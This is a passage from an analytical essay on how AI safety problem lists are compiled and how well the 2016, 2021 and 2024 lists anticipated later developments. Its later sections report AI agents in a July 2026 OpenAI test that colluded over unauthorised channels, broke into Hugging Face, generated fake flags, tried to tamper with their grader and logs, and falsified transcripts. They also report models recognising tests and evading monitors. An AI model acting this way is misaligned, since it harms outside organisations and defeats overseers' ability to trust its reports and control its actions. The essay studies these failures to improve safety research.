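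None of the 18 challenges in the language-model survey is about this possibility, yet four of its authors (Alan Chan, Anton Korinek, Philip Torr and Bengio) also signed the 2026 paper. An inclusion rule can evidently keep a concern out of a document even when some of its authors are willing to raise that concern elsewhere.

Chan and colleagues describe the concern as still speculative and the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed. They list four things that could slow the process, including diminishing returns to research and limits on computing power. One of their central quantities, r, measures whether a fully automated research workforce would improve fast enough to outpace diminishing returns. Progress would accelerate if r is above 1. Their central estimates of r for three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9, but in two of the three the 90% interval extends below 1. They call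 the uncertainty substantial in the main text and give the intervals in an endnote.

This is a counterexample to the claim that large groups of experts won't sign anything speculative, but it differs from a problem survey in how the authors came together. The convener of a paper about one concern can recruit people who already share it. In a field of 1,000 researchers, a view held by 10% has 100 supporters, and the convener needs only 22 of them. The length of the author list is poor evidence of how many experts agree, although the range of employers shows that the concern isn't confined to one company or university. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, adds that Pachocki, Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz signed in a personal capacity.

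The wording also made the paper easier to sign. Its title is a question, and its main claim is that an intelligence explosion is possible and would matter enough to justify preparation. Someone who puts the probability at 10% can accept that claim as readily as someone who puts it at 70%. Chan and colleagues don't report how much the 22 authors disagree, so Beatty's objection applies to this paper too.

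The evidence had also changed since 2024. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which reported that AI systems completed 1% of its research and development with only high-level supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. A concern can suddenly stop looking outlandish, and a survey that excluded it for lack of evidence will then be out of date on an important subject.

Some readers will get a more confident version of the claim. The summary on GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* page calls the evidence preliminary but doesn't say that it is mixed. In *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, Olson (2026) first tells Axios readers that the authors say self-improving models "will create" an intelligence explosion. He reports only further down that they consider one far from certain.

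### Dissenting notes and published ratings

The easiest remedy is a dissenting note, in which authors who disagree with the selection of problems name one they would have added or removed. The note adds only a paragraph to the survey and doesn't require the majority to change its mind. Readers also learn more from it than from a general disclaimer that some authors may disagree, because the note identifies the disagreement.

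Dissenting notes would be only a rough guide to opinion in the wider field. If three of 30 authors say that a problem should have been on the list, and the 30 are a random sample, the share of the field that agrees could plausibly be from 2% to 27%. A funder would still learn from the note that the concern has some expert support. Junior authors may be unwilling to contradict a senior colleague in print, so a convener who wants honest notes should probably allow anonymous ones.

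Conveners could also ask every author to rate each problem's importance and publish the distribution of ratings. An average alone would hide a minority concern. Suppose that, on a scale from 1 to 5, three authors rate a problem 5 and the other 27 rate it 1. Its average is 1.4, lower than that of a problem all 30 rate 2. Readers could see from the full distribution that only the first problem has strong supporters.

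The dispute over ice sheets offers a precedent. In a 2013 study, Bamber and Aspinall asked specialists individually how much the ice sheets would add to sea level by 2100, then combined their answers. The combined estimate had a median of 29 centimetres and a 5% chance of more than 84. These figures may be wrong, but a coastal planner can use them, whereas the main range in the IPCC's 2007 report gave no figure for the worst cases.

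Researchers outside the author list could also supply ratings. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. People with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower. The convener of an open-problem survey could still use a similar questionnaire about its candidate problems to see how far the authors' priorities differ from the field's.

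Publishing ratings has drawbacks too. Authors who know their ratings will be public may exaggerate them to help their own topics, and funders may consider only the top-rated topics. Like rankings, ratings would be easier to defend within one challenge than across a whole survey.

### Listing disagreement, or writing another list

Ziosi and colleagues make disagreement part of their classification. They label each problem as a lack of scientific or technical consensus, a conflict with established frameworks, or a failure of implementation. The labels are useful because the three kinds of problem need different responses. For example, a company's failure to follow an accepted practice doesn't call for more research. If the question is still unsettled, a regulator who writes a rule on it may have to rewrite the rule later.

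Ziosi and colleagues also count "productive disagreements" as problems, along with approaches that each have strengths and weaknesses. They don't assume that all these differences will or should disappear. This puts them closer to Solomon's position than most surveys, although they also hope the list will help people reach a meaningful and robust consensus.

The category is a limited remedy because it applies only to problems already on the list. It can show that experts disagree about the answer to a question, but not that some of them wanted to ask a different one. It also misses any concern that nobody in the author group raised, or that someone raised and the others cut.

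People whose concerns are left out of a consensus document can write their own list. Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics hosted and funded the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, which brought together more than 45 people in San Francisco on 19 November 2024. Twelve people spent six weeks preparing a 40-page background paper. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025) reports the results and has 20 named authors, including employees of Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face.

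They start from the view that openness can make AI safer. If developers publish a model's parameters and safety tools, outsiders can examine them, fix faults and adapt safeguards to other languages and cultures. In the language-model survey, Anwar and colleagues treat this as unsettled. They cite researchers who think some models may soon be too dangerous to release openly, and others who want evidence of the added risk before governments impose restrictions.

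François and colleagues recommend five research directions:

- ways for affected communities to take part in decisions about safety
- content filters that will still work as models change
- shared safety infrastructure for the whole open ecosystem
- stronger safeguards for AI agents
- broader classifications of harm

The first of these is close to question 187 of the 214 in the language-model survey, but a different group chose it as one of only five priorities. Other subjects get more equal weight in the two documents. For example, François and colleagues worry about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, and Anwar and colleagues devote part of a challenge to it.

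The rival agenda by François and colleagues has its own inclusion rule. They set out to study safety and openness together, and Mozilla had already helped to organise an open letter that called openness "an antidote not a poison". Someone who thinks open release is the main danger would have had little chance of getting that concern onto the list. An official will learn more from reading both documents than from either one, provided they know how each group chose its members.

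The groups overlap, too. Nouha Dziri, an author of the Columbia agenda, also contributed to the first *Singapore Consensus*, and Sayash Kapoor helped write the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Such people can carry a concern from one group to another, which may do more for it than a second document that the other group never reads.

Rival agendas also cost money. Mozilla and Columbia could pay for a conference, and some of the best-known people in AI co-wrote the intelligence-explosion paper. A few researchers working on agent foundations have neither advantage, so rival agendas work best for minorities that already have influential supporters.

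Conveners could publish the problems they considered and cut, with a sentence on why they cut each one. Anwar and colleagues do a little of this on their page of limitations. A fuller appendix would let readers distinguish a problem the authors rejected from one nobody mentioned. The cut problems would also serve as a comparison group for anyone who wants to measure the list's effect.

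## Old problem lists checked against later events

A list's omissions are easier to judge a few years later, when people know which problems arose. Three lists are old enough for a first check: the 2016 list by Amodei and colleagues, the 2021 list by Hendrycks and colleagues, and the 2024 language-model survey by Anwar and colleagues.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* started from the definitions of three of the 2016 problems and looked for a real case that fitted each one. This is a good way to find out what a definition leaves out, but it will nearly always turn up a match, because AI systems have gone wrong in so many ways. The check below instead takes five developments from reports on recent AI systems and looks for each one in the lists. The five were not chosen blind, since anyone who follows the field knows roughly what the lists contain.

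A development counts as named if the survey describes the same behaviour and treats it as needing research. It counts as partly named if the survey describes only a related problem or mentions the behaviour in passing, and as absent otherwise.

### The five developments

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 (Bengio et al.) states that, since January 2025, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Either behavior makes testing less reliable, because a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

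Groups of AI agents have also acted together without permission. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board that one agent had set up. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI confirms in its summary that the models communicated through unauthorised channels and got into other organisations' systems.

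Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. None of them had helped write the three lists. They took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from the text. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, so the more detailed figures are approximate.

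The evidence is weakest for the claim that models' written reasoning is becoming less readable. Many models write out intermediate steps before they act, and investigators rely on that text to learn why a model did something. METR's paraphrases of this reasoning mark some places where the investigators were unsure what it meant. This shows that parts of the text are hard to read, but researchers would need to compare successive models to show that it is getting harder.

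Finally, AI systems have begun to do AI research. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues mentioned this only as something that could dramatically accelerate progress before 2030. By September, it was already happening at Anthropic, according to the company's own figures, cited by Chan and colleagues.

The February report is not fully independent of the 2024 survey. Bengio, Stephen Casper and Atoosa Kasirzadeh worked on both, and six more of the survey's authors informally reviewed the report. The overlap could favour the survey in this comparison, since people tend to notice developments they have already written about.

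### Looking for each development in the lists

**Exploiting flaws in scoring.** Reward hacking is one of the five problems in the 2016 list, and Amodei and colleagues give six ways it can arise. One of them, which comes close to what happened in July 2026, is that an agent with a wide enough range of actions could tamper with whatever computes its score, such as a sensor or a circuit.

The OpenAI agents had to retrieve a piece of data called a flag to prove that they had broken into a target system. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. Within hours they worked out how to generate the flags without breaking in. They then looked for ways to make the result seem legitimate by replacing the target, altering the logs or interfering with the grading. According to METR, the attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. The 2016 list is about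 rewards during training, and these agents were trying to pass a test, but the mechanism is the same, so this development counts as one the list named.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe reward hacking under the name "proxy gaming". In their example, an agent in a boat-racing game got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats. They recommend regularly testing learned reward functions for loopholes. Anwar and colleagues also expect reward hacking from language-model agents that pursue goals, and they warn that an agent might learn to exploit the system that monitors it.

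**Recognising a test.** Amodei and colleagues propose "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that a well-behaved agent would leave alone. They add in one sentence that a capable enough agent might see through a trip wire, avoid it, and cause harm elsewhere that is harder to notice. Because they mention the problem so briefly, it counts as partly named.

The 2021 list is much more direct. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that future models may learn covert behaviour, and they support this with an experiment in which digital organisms evolved to detect when the experimenter was monitoring them, "played dead" during the check, and behaved differently afterwards. Their other example is Volkswagen, which built cars to evade emissions monitoring. They also suggest hiding known faults in models to test detection methods.

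The 2024 survey is harder to mark, but "partly named" seems fair. In discussing agent monitoring, Anwar and colleagues say that a model which understands its own situation might exploit its monitors. They cite an experiment by Meinke in which a language model, told that another model was scoring it, attacked the scorer and ignored its task. A more generous reader could count this passage as a full match. However, the seven sub-sections of their challenge on evaluations cover subjects such as leaked test questions and biased human judges, but not models that behave differently because they have recognised a test.

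Neither the 2016 list nor the 2021 list covers AI systems acting as a group without permission. The 2016 list discusses "multi-agent approaches", but these are ways for a machine to work with people and respect their interests. The 2021 list, by Hendrycks and colleagues, describes the 2010 Flash Crash, in which automated trading systems overreacted to one another and briefly wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value. Those systems interacted by accident and did not pursue a joint plan.

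The 2024 survey by Anwar and colleagues devotes an entire challenge to this problem. Besides collusion, they warn that a group of agents may manage something that no member could do alone. METR found agents doing this, reaching milestones together that they could not have reached separately, often because some ran experiments that risked failing their own task to get information for the rest.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) does not list the problem of AI systems' reasoning becoming less readable. The systems that researchers worried about at the time did not write out their reasoning, and the paper mentions transparency only as a neighbouring topic.

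The later lists come nearer to naming unreadable reasoning, but they mostly concern text that is easy to read and shouldn't be believed. Hendrycks and colleagues complain that language models produce fluent explanations that are entirely made up. Anwar and colleagues have a sub-section on written reasoning that misleads people about how a model reached its answer. Unreadable reasoning is a different fault, because the reader at least knows that something is missing. Anwar and colleagues also cover messages that agents hide in ordinary text, and warn that a method of inspecting models may stop working once developers train models to look good under it. These points are close enough to the problem that it counts as partly named in both lists.

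The 2016 list does not mention AI systems that do AI research. Neither do Hendrycks and colleagues, though they propose systems that repair insecure code, forecast political events and reason about values. In the 2024 survey, the topic does not appear in the headings of the 18 challenges or their sub-sections. The nearest passage is a remark that "self-improving" language models make it especially important to study how well a model evaluates itself. That remark concerns a model grading its own output, which is a small part of what a researcher does.

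| Development | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | Anwar and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models exploit flaws in their scoring | Named | Named | Named |
| Models recognise tests | Partly named | Named | Partly named |
| Groups of agents act without permission | Absent | Absent | Named |
| Written reasoning becomes less readable | Absent | Partly named | Partly named |
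| AI does AI research | Absent | Absent | Absent from the headings |

Reward hacking is still a relevant problem because any system that pursues a score, whatever technology it uses, can exploit the gap between the score and what its designer wanted. The entries on written reasoning and groups of agents became possible only once language models could reason in text and send one another messages.

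The gap on AI research needs another explanation, because the idea was not new. Amodei and colleagues avoided extreme scenarios because they thought these could lead to imprecise and needlessly speculative discussion, and the 2024 survey prioritized non-speculative problems. Avoiding speculative problems also keeps out many that never become pressing, but these are much harder to count.

### Entries that events have overtaken

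The experiments suggested in old problem lists have become outdated faster than the problems themselves. For example, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed teaching an agent to play Atari games from very few direct reward signals, and building a speech recogniser that estimates its own uncertainty reliably. These were sensible first steps in 2016, but a student looking for a project today would get little help from them.

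One of the 2016 proposals was to train a model to predict the reward, so that people would not have to judge everything a system did. The idea was not entirely new, since the paper cites earlier work that already did this with human feedback. It is now ordinary practice, as developers do much the same when they train a reward model for RLHF. Reward models have created new open problems, and the 2023 survey of RLHF has a long list of the ways in which they fail.

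Side effects remain a problem in a different form. In 2016 the worry was that a robot would break a vase in its path because its numerical objective didn't include the vase. Users now instruct language-model agents in ordinary language, but their instructions leave out just as much. Anwar and colleagues cite a study by Ruan and colleagues in which agents filled such gaps with unjustified assumptions and then took risky actions.

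One warning in the 2021 list has come true. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that language models adapted for hacking could let people without specialised skills carry out attacks. They called the severity of this risk speculative and noted that very few researchers were studying deep learning for computer security. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI companies have since found criminals and government-linked groups using AI tools in cyberattacks. The 2021 warning was about human attackers, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway.

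The same list suggested building a system that could do well in a philosophy olympiad, as other researchers were trying to do for the mathematics olympiad. By early 2026, leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions.

Even the 2024 survey is partly out of date. Anwar and colleagues complained that people generally tested language models without tools such as code interpreters or internet access, and so underestimated what the models could do. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had tools, including a shared store of software packages, which they used to find one another, leave messages and eventually get out of their test environment. Testers who give agents realistic tools learn more about their abilities but also take on some of the risk of real use.

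### Hindsight and luck

Anyone who knows what happened can find a forecast of it almost anywhere. The sentence about trip wires looks like a good prediction now, but a reader in 2016 would have had little reason to notice it among about a dozen proposals for dealing with reward hacking. Broad entries are even easier to match to later events. Hendrycks and colleagues ask for models that withstand "Black Swan" events, which are rare, extreme and unexpected. Nearly any surprise would fit that description, so it doesn't count toward the marks above.

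Longer lists are also more likely to match a later development by luck. Suppose that each entry has a 0.5% chance of matching a given development by luck, independently of the other entries. The chance of at least one match would be about 2.5% for the five entries in the 2016 list, 7% for the 14 topics with their own statement of motivation in the 2021 list, and 66% for the 214 questions in the 2024 survey.

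| List | Entries | Matches expected by luck, out of 5 | Developments at least partly named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | 5 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 14 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Anwar and colleagues | 214 | 3.3 | 4 |

On these assumptions, the shorter lists had far more matches than expected by chance, while the 2024 survey had only slightly more. But the 0.5% figure is invented, and the result depends on what counts as an entry. If the survey's 18 challenges are the entries, only 0.4 matches would be expected by chance. A single problem from 2016, such as reward hacking, is also broader than one of the survey's questions, so it should match more often. The calculation is a reason not to rank the lists by number of matches, but it can't provide a better ranking.

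The counts also depend on which developments are chosen. Bengio and colleagues report two others that could have been included. AI has been used in real cyberattacks, and several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons. The 2024 survey by Anwar and colleagues has sub-sections on both subjects. The 2021 list has a topic on cyberattacks and briefly mentions research on novel weapons, while the 2016 list by Amodei and colleagues treats deliberate misuse as a neighbouring field. If both developments were included, the 2024 survey would have named four of the seven, and the 2016 list would still have named one.

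A stricter version of the exercise would be easy to organise. Several readers would independently check the lists against a set of developments that included some that never happened, such as a made-up failure of medical robots. If they found the invented developments in the lists about as often as the real ones, the matches would be very weak evidence of foresight. The readers should also record which entries never became pressing. A convener can avoid missing anything by predicting everything, but a student choosing one topic needs to know how many of the warnings were false.

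### Whether research had followed

Naming a problem early is of little use unless people then work on it, and people did work on reward hacking. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues described the existing research as mostly theoretical and asked for experiments. By 2024, Anwar and colleagues could cite several later studies, though these citations don't show how much of the work the 2016 list prompted. The work also didn't prevent the agents in July 2026 from trying to cheat their scorer.

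Researchers also followed up on side effects. Anwar and colleagues cite methods that make an agent cautious, get it to ask for clarification, or let it infer people's preferences from the state of its surroundings. Most of this work used reinforcement-learning agents in simplified settings. According to the survey, it is unclear how well these methods would work for language-model agents in new situations. Researchers can therefore study a listed problem for years and still have no tested remedy when the technology changes.

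Collusion had been on a major list for only two years. Some research already existed, including the study by Motwani and colleagues, but much of it was about hidden messages. The agents in July communicated by creating folders in the package store, with long names that spelled out their requests. Developers can paraphrase the messages between agents to destroy hidden content, but only if they know the agents have a way to send messages. The survey mentions open communication as a form of collusion, but most of the countermeasures it suggests are for hidden communication.

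OpenAI had also seen the behaviour itself. The contents page of its technical report lists one section on agents that used the package store to communicate in May and another on agents that compromised the store and caused an outage in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. A longer list of open problems would not have helped with that. Ziosi and colleagues' classification would probably count this as an implementation failure, since keeping untrusted programs apart is a familiar task in computer security.

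The scorer was an even simpler case. The agents went to great lengths because they assumed it would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not built that check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had generated. One remedy for reward hacking in the 2016 list is "careful engineering", including practical tests for bugs that an agent could exploit.

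Monitoring is a harder problem that the lists identified and researchers still haven't solved. Anwar and colleagues thought it was possible that no single monitoring method would be reliable enough, and asked for combinations of methods with different weaknesses. The July agents did extensive research on how to falsify their own transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command, though all the cases were small. Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood Research, was already an expert on the problem. The 2024 survey cites a study on monitoring untrusted models of which he was the first author, but OpenAI brought him in only after the attack.

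It also remains unclear why so many agents joined in. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to establish whether copies of a model colluded and whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. Question 50 in the 2024 survey is very similar, asking whether deception and other undesirable behaviour come from specific training data, and how developers could change their training to prevent it. METR expects that fully investigating a single incident could take weeks or months.
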